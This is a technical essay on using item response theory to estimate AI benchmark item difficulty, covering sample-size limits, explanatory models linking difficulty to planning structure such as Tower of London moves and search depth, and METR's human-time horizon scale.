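Researchers mostly use IRT to test whether a few benchmark items can stand in for many. In an early example, tinyBenchmarks, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) grouped items with similar patterns of right and wrong answers, kept a representative of each group and used IRT to estimate the score on the full benchmark. According to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, tinyBenchmarks and a successor, metabench, shrink leaderboards to 1–3% of their items.

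Truong and colleagues then built adaptive testing into HELM, Stanford's framework for evaluating language models, and published question difficulties for its 22 datasets. They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, which they had kept out of the calibration, using the Civil Comments dataset. Over the first 200 questions, adaptive selection came much closer than random selection to the ability estimated from the whole dataset. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model on one dataset, and the whole-dataset ability was itself a Rasch estimate.

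The AI Security Institute ran a broader test. For each of 20 random splits, it calibrated on 75% of the models and predicted the full scores of the other 25%. On three benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, at 1% to 3% of the cost of running the whole benchmark. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

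Krumdick and colleagues tried the harder problem of predicting a new model's performance on tasks it had not attempted. They used 55 models at a time to calibrate a version of IRT that gives each model several abilities, and tested it on 10 other models. Once a new model had answered 16 items, the predictions for 112 unseen tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average.

Random selection remains competitive with methods such as tinyBenchmarks. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), tinyBenchmarks had an average error of 3.25 against 3.88 for random subsets in one comparison, but 6.47 against 1.32 in another. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) finds that telling similar models apart takes larger subsets, and that random subsets of that size are often good enough.

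Evaluators of frontier models face a more serious problem, because the models available for calibration are always older and usually weaker. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), when the calibration used only weaker models and the test used the top 30%, plain random sampling beat all but one of the other methods. An IRT-based method was among those it beat.

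Other projects concentrate on rankings. Zhou and colleagues developed PSN-IRT, which uses one neural network to estimate a model's ability and another to estimate four parameters per item: difficulty, discrimination, a guessing floor and a ceiling on success. They fitted it to the answers of 12 models on 41,871 items. It predicted held-out answers with 80% accuracy, compared with 72% for standard estimation of the same four-parameter model. They then ranked the stronger models using only the 1,000 most informative items. This ranking's agreement with rankings based on human preferences was 0.90 by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings. With all the items, it was 0.24.

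That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the two values are what a ranking of seven models would give. Seven models form 21 pairs, and the values correspond to 1 pair ordered differently from the human ranking in the first case and 8 in the second. The ranked models were also among those whose answers were used to choose the items.

IRT can also show which benchmarks measure the same thing. *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the non-profit AI laboratory Ai2, fitted an IRT model with several abilities to the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. The fit used no information about what each benchmark was for, and it produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning. The questions in BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, depended more on reasoning than on safety.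 Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three dimensions for their eight safety benchmarks, and those three accounted for 77% of the variation in ability between models. The number of dimensions depends partly on which benchmarks are included, and Ai2 used six that tested reasoning and ten from a safety suite.

None of these results shows what makes an item hard. Rankings, score predictions and savings all need only a number for each item indicating which models tend to solve it. Once the answers are graded, most of these methods would give the same results without the question text. PSN-IRT represents each item only by an identifying code, and when Zhou and colleagues replaced the codes with a numerical summary of the question's text, prediction got slightly worse. Calibrating a planning test, however well, would not show what makes its items hard either. Predicting difficulty from features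 of the problem, such as plan length, is a separate task.

It would also require accurate item difficulties as prediction targets. Predicting scores well doesn't guarantee that the difficulties are accurate, because errors in individual items tend to average out over a whole test.

### Few models and many items

The table gives the size of each project and the smallest standard error that a Rasch difficulty could have with that many models.

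| Project | Models | Items | Smallest possible error in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (PSN-IRT) | 12 | 41,871 | 0.58 |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 109,564 | 0.25 |
| Ai2 (BenchMIRT) | 100 | over 34,000 | 0.20 |
| Truong and colleagues (HELM) | 183 | over 78,000 | 0.15 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192 | 5,067 | 0.14 |

The last column comes from the information formula, which applies to items as well as models. Each model that answers an item once adds P(1 − P) to the information about that item's difficulty. This is never more than 0.25, so with N models the standard error is at least 2/√N. It equals 2/√N only if every model's ability is known exactly and matches the item's difficulty. Adding more items makes the estimates of the models' abilities more precise, but does little to improve the difficulty estimate for any one item.

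The same calculation gives the number of models needed to tell two items apart. For the gap between two difficulties to be twice its standard error, the number of models must be at least 32 divided by the square of the gap. A gap of 1 unit, as between neighbouring items in the toy test, requires at least 32 models. A gap of 0.3 requires at least 356, more than any project in the table had. If each extra planning step adds only a little difficulty, the usual number of models is too small to distinguish a six-step item from a seven-step one.

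Takayama and Shimizu also found this in simulations with 25 to 1,000 respondents. From 100 respondents upwards, the error in the item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of respondents, so halving the error took four times as many respondents.

Discrimination is even harder to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two halves, calibrated on each half separately and picked the 25 items that discriminated best in the first half. In the second half, those items had only 28% of their first-half discrimination on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on HarmBench, because many of the first-half estimates were high by chance. Short tests select items for high estimated discrimination, so they also favor items whose discrimination was overestimated.

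With so few models, the choice of estimation method also matters. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined this with artificial data, which have the advantage that the true abilities and difficulties are known. They took item parameters and distributions of ability from six widely used benchmarks and generated response matrices under three common IRT models. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they compared four estimation tools from recent benchmark studies:

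- Marginal maximum likelihood assumes a distribution of abilities and averages over it, so it can estimate the items without first estimating each model.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a large number of plausible sets of parameters, and their spread shows the uncertainty.
- Variational inference replaces that spread with a simpler shape that is faster to compute.
- The neural estimator uses paired networks for models and items, as PSN-IRT does.

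Jiang and colleagues assessed whether each tool could run on large data, how well it recovered rankings and item characteristics, and how well it predicted performance. Classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Estimators that could handle the size could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or their abilities were far from normally distributed. A run that finishes without an error message is therefore little evidence that its estimates are reliable, and an evaluator with a large benchmark and few models may have no good option.

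PSN-IRT's data have both of the features that caused trouble. The data cover only 12 models, and the distribution has two humps because Zhou and colleagues deliberately combined eight strong models with four weak ones. To check the stability of their estimates, they refitted on random subsets of the items, and the resulting difficulties correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with those from the full set. But each refit used the same 12 models, so the check doesn't measure how much the difficulties would change with 12 others. PSN-IRT also gave each parameter as a single number with no margin of error. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds margins of error for ability and difficulty.

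### Related models

A matrix can have far more rows than independent respondents. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, has results for thousands of models, but Krumdick and colleagues point out that most are adapted from a small set of base models. Of the 192 models in the AI Security Institute study, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

Models from the same family tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Takayama and Shimizu plotted estimated ability against average score for thousands of leaderboard models in one MMLU subject, high school government and politics. The points formed several separate curved bands, one consisting mostly of models derived from Mistral. Models with the same average score had different estimated abilities depending on their family, because each family did well on a different mix of items.

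The usual standard errors treat each model as an independent draw, so they are too small when models are related. Survey statisticians have a standard correction. If N respondents come in families of m, and errors within a family have a correlation of r, the sample is equivalent to about N / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent respondents. With a correlation of 0.5, 200 models in 20 families of ten are equivalent to about 36 independent models, and the smallest possible standard error of an item's difficulty rises from 0.14 to 0.33. The 0.5 is made up for illustration, and evaluators would need to estimate the correlation for their own data.

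In a planning test, running one model at five reasoning budgets adds five rows to the matrix, but all five share the model's training and any planning tricks it has learned. A model family trained on Blocksworld problems might also do well on long Blocksworld items for reasons unrelated to planning depth. If that family makes up a fifth of the matrix, it will lower the estimated difficulty of those items for every model. The evaluator can treat each family as a single unit when computing standard errors, which makes the error bars more accurate and usually wider.

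### Priors, answer probabilities and pooling

The most common remedy is a prior, an assumption made before seeing any answers about which parameter values are likely. Priors on the item parameters limit extreme estimates. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' split-half test, these priors raised the share of discrimination that the selected items kept from 28% to 68% on AdvBench and from 38% to 76% on HarmBench.

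A prior also gives a finite difficulty to an item that every model solves, but that number comes mostly from the prior. If the evaluator assumes that difficulties are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate for the toy item that A, B and C all solve is −0.6. With a standard deviation of 3, it is −1.9, although the models' answers are the same. A step count based on the positions of such items would therefore reflect the evaluator's assumption.

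Another remedy is to score each model's answers in more detail. A right-or-wrong score treats a confident success and a lucky one alike, but some evaluation systems also report the probability a model gave to the correct option. Takayama and Shimizu's method uses this probability in the 2PL in place of the 1 or 0, and models with only right-or-wrong scores can stay in the same matrix. The probability varies less than a single right-or-wrong answer with the same average, so each model contributes more information. In their simulations, which started with 100 models scored right or wrong, adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong.

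The simulations assume that a model's average probability equals its success rate, which isn't always true in real data. Takayama and Shimizu had both option probabilities and right-or-wrong scores for 22 models, and the right-or-wrong scores tended to give higher ability estimates. One likely reason is that a model that puts 60% on the correct option usually counts as fully right if it must pick one, but earns only 0.6 if the evaluator uses the probability. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which applies IRT to questions about cultural knowledge, found that right-or-wrong scores predicted held-out answers better than option probabilities did, and attributes this to the probabilities being noisy and poorly calibrated.

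An item can lack a usable difficulty even when the data include probabilities and a large number of models. Takayama and Shimizu's MMLU data cover more than 6,500 models, most of them with probabilities, yet 3,697 of the 14,042 items had an estimated discrimination of zero. Such an item has a flat response curve that never crosses 50%, so its difficulty is undefined. These items were common in mathematics, making up 58 of the 100 items in college mathematics, compared with 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. The models had to answer without written working, which may be why problems that take several steps separated them so poorly.

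In planning evaluations, answer probabilities are useful mainly for questions that ask for a short answer straight away, such as one node in a star graph. They don't suit whole plans, because many plans may be valid and the probability of one reference plan leaves out the rest. The probability of a correct answer also isn't directly available when a model reasons first, since it depends on which line of reasoning the model writes.

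Evaluators can instead run the model several times and use its success rate, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* does. If the response curve described every model perfectly, running each model four times would provide as much information as running four times as many models once. But a model's particular strengths and weaknesses recur in every run. Takayama and Shimizu likewise note that repeated queries reduce the noise in a model's result but don't add respondents.

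The last remedy is to pool items. An evaluator can generate a hundred planning problems with the same number of steps and estimate one average difficulty for the group, which takes far fewer models than estimating a hundred separate difficulties. Pooling doesn't help if every model solves or every model fails the whole group, and weaknesses shared by a model family can affect all hundred problems at once. It also assumes from the start that the number of steps determines difficulty, so it hides any differences within the group. For example, if half of the problems have a shortcut, the average won't accurately describe the difficulty of either half.

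## Predicting item difficulty from planning structure

Pooling assumes that problems with the same number of steps are equally hard. An explanatory item response model tests that assumption by predicting each item's difficulty from known features, such as the length of its shortest plan, and measuring how far the actual difficulties differ from the predictions. The model takes the step counts from the problems themselves and uses the answers to estimate how much difficulty each step adds.

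### Difficulty as a weighted sum

*The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces these models back to the linear logistic test model (LLTM), which Fischer published in 1973. The LLTM keeps the Rasch curve, in which success depends on the gap between ability θ and difficulty b, but items no longer have freely estimated difficulties. Instead, b is a weighted sum of the item's features. With two features, a planning test might use

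b = c + η₁ × moves + η₂ × search depth

The constant c fixes the zero point, and each weight η is the difficulty added by one more unit of its feature. The evaluator records the features before anyone takes the test, so fitting only has to estimate the weights. A test with 24 items then has three unknown item parameters instead of 24.

In research on the Tower of London puzzle, search depth is the number of moves the solver must make before the first disk can go to its final place. Shallice designed the puzzle to detect planning problems in people with frontal lobe damage. Coloured balls or disks sit on three rods of different heights. The solver must turn a starting arrangement into a goal arrangement by moving one disk at a time from the top of a rod, usually in a stated minimum number of moves.

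In *Planning Following Stroke*, Andrews, Halford and colleagues (2014) used a version with four disks. At the start, yellow sits on white on the first rod, and blue sits on black on the third. In one problem, all four disks must end up on the third rod, with yellow on top of white. The solver moves yellow to the middle rod, moves white to the third rod, and then moves yellow on top of white. The problem takes three moves and has a search depth of 1, because only the first move is preparatory. Another problem takes six moves and also has a search depth of 1.

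Search depth matches planning depth more closely than the number of moves does, because a solver has to look past the preparatory moves to see what they are for. The match is imperfect because search depth covers only the start of the plan and assumes that the solver takes the shortest route.

Suppose that fitting the model gave these weights, which are invented:

b = −4 + 0.5 × moves + 1.0 × search depth

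| Item | Moves | Search depth | Predicted b | Chance of success at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1 | −1.0 | 73% |
| Q | 5 | 1 | −0.5 | 62% |
| R | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 38% |
| S | 6 | 2 | 1.0 | 27% |

Q and R have the same number of moves, but R is one unit harder. Each extra move multiplies a respondent's odds of success by 0.61, and each extra level of search depth multiplies them by 0.37.

### Items with the same features can differ

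In the plain LLTM, two items with the same features must have exactly the same difficulty, which is rarely true of real items. In *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* (2018), Loe, Sun and colleagues had 570 people complete number series such as 1, 2, 4, 7. They coded each series by the mental operations it seemed to require, such as noticing that two series are interleaved. These features explained 69% of the variance in the Rasch difficulties of 49 items, leaving 31% that the plain LLTM cannot account for.

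Janssen and colleagues had earlier extended the LLTM by adding an error term for each item:

b = c + η₁ × moves + η₂ × search depth + ε

Here ε is the amount by which an item is harder or easier than its features predict. Fitting the model estimates the weights and σ, the standard deviation of these errors. Loe and colleagues fitted both versions to the same answers. The weights were similar, but the certainty about them differed. All five operations had statistically significant effects in the plain LLTM, but one was no longer significant once the model included item errors. The version with errors also fitted the data far better.

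The plain LLTM is overconfident because it treats every answer as new evidence about the weights, even though all the respondents answer the same items. If one five-move problem has a confusing layout, the confusion affects everyone's answers, and recruiting more people only makes the estimate of its effect more precise.

On a test with eight items at each of four, five and six moves, the weight for moves, considered alone, would have a standard error of about 0.016 at best under the plain LLTM with 1,000 respondents. If σ is 0.6, the item errors alone contribute 0.15 to the standard error, however many people take the test.

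*Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* reports simulations of the same mistake. A test that ignored variation between items produced false positives in more than 10% of runs under every condition, although its nominal error rate was 5%. With 50 participants and only 12 items, the false positive rate reached 20%.

The remedy is to add items, which is practical in AI evaluation because models are scarce but a program can generate hundreds of planning problems. With 100 models and 400 items spread evenly over the same three lengths, the standard error of the weight could fall to about 0.04. That figure assumes an extra move affects every model equally. If an extra move hurts some model families much more than others, the evaluator also needs to test more families.

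### Converting difficulty into equivalent steps

Dividing a difference in difficulty by the weight for moves converts it into equivalent moves. Items P and S are 2 units apart, so the gap is equivalent to 2 / 0.5 = 4 moves. S has only two more moves than P, and its greater search depth accounts for the other two equivalent moves. The same gap is also equivalent to two levels of search depth. The conversion therefore shows how much of one feature adds the same difficulty as a given amount of another, but it doesn't recover the number of steps in an item.

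Expressing a difference on an IRT scale as a number of moves avoids two of the scale's problems, because a difference of four moves is still four moves after the evaluator shifts the zero or changes the unit. The conversion fails if the shape of the scale changes. If the evaluator replaces difficulty b with e^b, each extra move multiplies difficulty instead of adding to it, and no fixed number of units corresponds to a move.

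The conversion is valid only if each extra move adds the same difficulty across the range in question. An evaluator can check this by giving each plan length its own weight and seeing whether the weights rise by equal amounts. The formula must also include anything else that changes as plans get longer, such as the number of objects to keep track of. Otherwise the weight for moves will include those effects.

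The weights must also be the same for all respondents. But a solver who knows a rule for choosing each move may do almost as well when the plan gets longer, and Tower of London solvers fall into groups that use different strategies.

Even if all this holds, the conversion applies to the difficulty predicted from the features, not to a single item's raw difficulty. With σ at 0.6, an item's own quirks typically make it harder or easier by the equivalent of 1.2 moves.

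Uncertainty in the weight also carries over to the estimate in moves. In the 24-item example, the plain LLTM would give a 95% confidence interval of 3.8 to 4.3 moves for the 2-unit gap. Including item errors in the model widens the interval to between 2.5 and nearly 10 moves.

### What makes Tower of London problems hard

Shallice's original test had twelve problems of two to five moves and measured difficulty by the number of moves. According to *Performance of Humans vs. Exploration Algorithms on the Tower of London Test*, problems with the same number of moves can differ markedly in difficulty, which depends on the space of possible arrangements the solver has to search.

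McKinlay, Kaller and colleagues (2008), in *Planning in Parkinson's disease*, tested this with 30 patients and 30 healthy people of similar age. In the first part, healthy participants solved 100% of the three-move problems, 92% of the four-move and 94% of the five-move. The four- and five-move scores did not differ significantly, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show.

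The second part is more convincing, because every problem took exactly five moves. Both groups did worse when the search depth was two instead of one. McKinlay and colleagues also varied how clearly the goal showed the order of the moves. When the goal is a single stack, the bottom ball has to go in first, but a goal with the balls on separate rods gives no such clue. Ambiguous goals lowered the patients' accuracy and had no clear effect on the healthy group, so a single weight for goal ambiguity would be wrong for at least one of the groups.

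The best evidence that structure predicts difficulty comes from Debelak, Egle and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Planning Ability*. They gave 24 problems of four to six moves to 798 people aged 16 to 84. The problems varied systematically in number of moves, search depth and goal ambiguity, and together these features predicted item difficulty with a correlation of 0.89. One factor explained most of the performance, though there were some smaller ones. The item difficulties were stable across age, sex, education and planning ability.

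This is an impressive result for a psychological test. The three features explained 79% of the variance in the 24 item difficulties, whereas three meaningless features would explain about 13% by chance. The unexplained 21% still matters for inferring planning steps from the scale, because the typical prediction misses by almost half the standard deviation of the difficulties. The correlation also reflects all three features together, so it can't be attributed to the number of moves alone.

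The effects of these features are hard to separate when the features increase together. Andrews and colleagues gave 15 problems to 43 people who had had a stroke and 40 who had not. The number of moves ranged from two to nine and correlated with search depth at 0.83. Each feature correlated with accuracy at about −0.9, so either one alone appears to explain accuracy very well.

Andrews and colleagues then put the number of moves and search depth into a regression with relational complexity, the number of related pieces of information a solver must hold in mind at once during the hardest step. The three measures explained 88% of the variance in accuracy. Only 8.3% was unique to the number of moves and 6.6% to search depth, while 73% was shared. In an LLTM, a correlation of 0.83 between two features makes the standard errors of their weights about 1.8 times as large as if the features were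 uncorrelated.

The procedure may have strengthened the link between moves and accuracy, because everyone received the problems in the same order, with those expected to be hardest mostly at the end, and testing stopped after two failures in a row. Relational complexity is also a reason to doubt that adding up steps predicts difficulty. If difficulty depends on the most demanding step, a long plan made of easy steps should be easy, apart from the risk of slips.

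*Construct Validity of the Tower of London Test* (2025) extends this work to veterans with mild traumatic brain injury. It develops a construct specification equation, a regression formula that predicts item difficulty from problem characteristics. The paper presents such an equation as new for the Tower of London, although Debelak and colleagues had already predicted difficulty from problem structure. A separate equation for people with brain injuries is still useful because goal ambiguity affected McKinlay and colleagues' patients differently from healthy people.

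### Reasoning steps in AI benchmarks

For AI models, the largest comparison of this kind gives a much weaker result. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted the Rasch model to six benchmarks, each with answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared the fitted difficulties with common measures of question difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps.

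Most of these measures had little relation to difficulty for the models. The rank correlation between difficulty and the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but −0.08 in MATH, a set of competition problems, so the GSM8K result did not generalize even to another mathematics benchmark. The correlation between difficulty and answer length was 0.56 in MATH but −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

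Poor estimates of difficulty are an unlikely explanation. With more than 4,000 models, the sampling error of each estimate is small, even if many of the models are related. The estimates also held for the Qwen3 models, which were not in the calibration data. Their accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the items to the hardest.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task difficult for language models differs from what people consider hard. Their step-count data don't support this conclusion, because the number of reasoning steps describes a solution and doesn't measure how people perform. Step count might be a poor predictor of human performance on MATH too, just as the number of moves alone is for some Tower of London problems.

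A step in a mathematical solution has no fixed size. One step may be a simple addition and another an insight that most solvers would miss. Planning problems have an advantage here because their rules define exactly what counts as an action.

### Predicting which coding tasks will be hard

A richer set of features predicts difficulty better. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) studied four benchmarks for coding agents, which are language models with tools for working on software. They estimated each task's Rasch difficulty, then predicted it from 15 features using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights.

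AI models rated the features on fixed scales after seeing the task, its tests and a reference solution, and in some cases after exploring the code. The features included how much of the code the agent would need to understand and how complex the solution was. None was a count of steps, and the closest to one was logical reasoning, rated from 1 for mechanical execution to 5 for deep reasoning about a system's behaviour.

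The table shows the chance that each method assigns a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The baseline uses only the average success rate of the agent or its underlying model. The last column uses Rasch difficulties estimated from the same answers being predicted, so it is a ceiling for this type of model.

| What the method had to predict | Baseline | Rated features | Ceiling |
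|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro (harder bug fixing) | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| New tasks, GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| An entirely new benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| An entirely new benchmark, GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

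The features clearly improve predictions, even on a benchmark not used in training. But they usually close less than half of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, and they leave out much of what makes a coding task hard. Ge and colleagues describe their predictions for entirely new benchmarks as a coarse first estimate.

The weights are also hard to interpret. Ridge regression tends to spread weight across correlated features, so the weight for logical reasoning doesn't show how much harder a task would become if it required more reasoning and nothing else changed. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are predictive. They can't tell whether the tests and the surrounding code make a task hard or merely reveal difficulty already present in the problem statement. To find out, they suggest building tasks that differ in only one aspect.

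### Demand scales that need no population

All these studies need a population of respondents to estimate item difficulties. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) takes inspiration from the LLTM but needs no respondents, because it sets each item's position by written criteria before any model answers it.

The method has 18 scales, each for one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with a description and three example questions for each level. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the levels that five people agreed on after discussion.

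A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues use only items on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. For Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural science, that left 3,785 items and gave an ability of 4.3. Unlike an ability on an ordinary IRT scale, this number would not change if stronger models joined the study. Ability can be estimated from a single model, so the shortage of respondents matters much less.

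The Volume scale, which bears directly on counting steps, rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need to complete the task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues keep it separate because a tester can make an item harder by bundling easy tasks together. For example, a model that gets simple additions right 95% of the time will pass an item that requires ten correct additions only 60% of the time. That item is harder than a single addition, but it demands no more quantitative reasoning. Similarly, when a fixed rule produces a long Tower of Hanoi solution, each extra move adds volume but requires no additional look-ahead.

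None of the 18 scales measures planning depth. An evaluator could add one, and for generated problems a program could compute each problem's level, so a language model would not have to judge it. The score would then have a concrete meaning, such as "succeeds half the time on problems that require six steps of look-ahead". It would still depend on the methods the evaluator assumes solvers use.

The existing levels are not step counts, and moving from level 2 to level 3 may not add as much difficulty as moving from 3 to 4. Setting the levels in advance also doesn't show that they cause failure. That has to be tested against the models' answers, which is harder when demands overlap, and two pairs of scales had correlations above 0.8 across the whole set of items.

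### From correlation to cause

The size of a correlation depends heavily on which items are in the test, so a correlation of 0.89 in a carefully designed set of problems does not settle whether planning structure causes difficulty. Suppose that each extra move adds 0.5 to difficulty in every test. If the item errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the items have four to six moves in equal numbers, moves and difficulty correlate at 0.56. If the items have two to twenty moves instead, the correlation is 0.98. If other features then vary freely, so that the standard deviation of the errors rises to 3, the correlation falls to 0.67.

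Steps may still matter in Kordi and colleagues' benchmarks despite the low correlations, because the questions differ in many other respects. The high correlation in Debelak and colleagues' test doesn't show that steps would be the main influence on difficulty in a benchmark where subject matter, wording and the number of possible actions all vary.

A good fit over a short range also does not support extrapolation. Suppose that difficulty rises by 0.5 per move, as in the LLTM, or by 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the number of moves. If the two formulas are set to agree at five moves, they differ by less than 0.06 at four and six moves, so no realistic test could distinguish them. At 50 moves, the problem is 22.5 units harder than the five-move problem under the first formula, but only 5.8 units harder under the second.

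Even within the tested range, a feature can predict difficulty without causing it. In the toy Blocksworld items, the numbers of actions and facts increase along with tower height, so a formula based on any one of these features would fit equally well, even if only one affects the solver's performance.

Stenner and Stone (2003), in *Item Specification vs. Item Banking*, argue that the best evidence for what makes items difficult comes from deliberately changing the supposed causes. Their example is the Knox Cube Test, in which a person repeats a pattern that an examiner taps on a series of cubes. A formula based on the number of taps and the distance between them explained 98% of the variance in item difficulty. When part of the scale had too few items, the test's developer used the formula to design new ones, and their difficulties came out as predicted. Stenner and Stone conclude that the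 formula describes the causes of difficulty. Predicting the difficulty of new items is a much tougher test than fitting old ones, but there were only four new items, all of the same kind as those used to derive the formula.

Their article also takes the close linear fit as evidence that the Rasch scale has equal intervals. The fit does give a reason to prefer that scale for the Knox test, since equal changes in the features correspond to equal changes in difficulty. But in a planning test with only four to six moves, a straight line would fit many differently shaped scales almost as well.

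For AI planning tests, the equivalent experiment would vary look-ahead and plan length separately. An evaluator could lengthen a Blocksworld plan without requiring more look-ahead, or deepen a star graph while still asking for only one node. The evaluator would fit the weights on some of the items, predict the difficulties of new items, and then give the new items to models that had no part in the calibration. If the weight for look-ahead also predicted difficulty in a third type of puzzle, with different rules and a different answer format, evaluators would have good reason to think that look-ahead itself makes problems harder for those models, at least over the depths tested.

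## Human working time as a difficulty scale

An explanatory model estimates how much difficulty each feature adds. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses one feature as the scale itself, the time a human expert needs to complete a task. An AI model with a "50% time horizon" of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and it is the most developed attempt to give an AI ability scale an external unit. The unit is minutes, but a scale in planning steps would have most of the same problems.

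### From minutes to success rates

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR times professionals as they do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had too few valid times and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model typically attempts each task eight times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

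In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR gives the formula for an AI model's chance of success:

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the AI model's 50% horizon, and β is a slope that sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the AI model's results most probable. It also weights each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

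With a slope of 1, the formula reduces to P = h / (h + t). An AI model with a horizon of 60 minutes succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. This is the Rasch model with θ = log h and b = log t. For a 15-minute task, θ is 4.09 and b is 2.71, so the probability of success is σ(4.09 − 2.71) = 0.80.

A Rasch calibration estimates task difficulty, b, from the AI models' answers, while METR sets it in advance from human working time. METR can therefore fit each AI model separately, and adding a stronger model doesn't change the others' estimates. Tasks that every AI model solves still have a position on the scale. The scale also has a true zero and an easily understood unit.

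METR's standard version departs from the Rasch model by giving each AI model its own slope. Two invented AI models show the effect.

| Human time | X (horizon 2 hours, slope 0.5) | Y (horizon 1 hour, slope 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 85% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 74% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 59% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 41% | 20% |

X has twice the 50% horizon of Y, but its 80% horizon, the human working time at which success is 80% likely, is only 7.5 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for Y. Which is more able depends on the success rate the evaluator cares about.

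Fitting a separate slope for each AI model can also lower a model's 50% horizon when it succeeds on more short tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon METR had measured by March 2026, sometimes failed very short tasks. The formula allows for almost no such failures, so fitting them flattened the whole curve and moved its 50% point to longer tasks. When METR changed all results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

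METR then tried a single slope for all AI models, along with about ten other curves. It left out one task family at a time and predicted the results on that family. The single slope, which is the version closest to the Rasch model, gave the best predictions.

### Letting difficulty depart from human time

METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and that tasks of equal length are equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, drop both assumptions. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models with an explanatory item response model in which

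b = f(log t) + family effect + task error

The function f can be any smooth curve that never decreases, and the family effect is the extra difficulty that tasks in one family share. Nguyen and Fithian also allow an AI model's repeated attempts at a task to be correlated. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of attempts are all passes or all fails, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

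The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon. If difficulty rises by 0.2 between 4 and 15 minutes, an AI model whose ability grows by 0.2 nearly quadruples its horizon, although its odds of success on each task rise by 22%. On a straight line with a slope of 0.6, roughly what METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply, the same jump would require odds 2.2 times as high.

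To check the new curve, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on task families they had left out of the fit. Their model scored better on average than METR's single-slope version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the two curves were almost the same for the strongest models. The flat stretch therefore matters more for interpreting progress in the GPT-4 era than for judging recent models.

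Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI model a plain Rasch ability, with no reference to minutes. After a linear rescaling, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own horizons do. METR's chart therefore shows ability on this suite very well, but the time labels on its axis are doubtful, at least between 2 and 30 minutes.

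A separate Bayesian reanalysis kept the straight line but let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. One standard deviation of unexplained difficulty was equivalent to a 4.7-fold change in human time, so a 10-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is about as hard as a typical 47-minute task.

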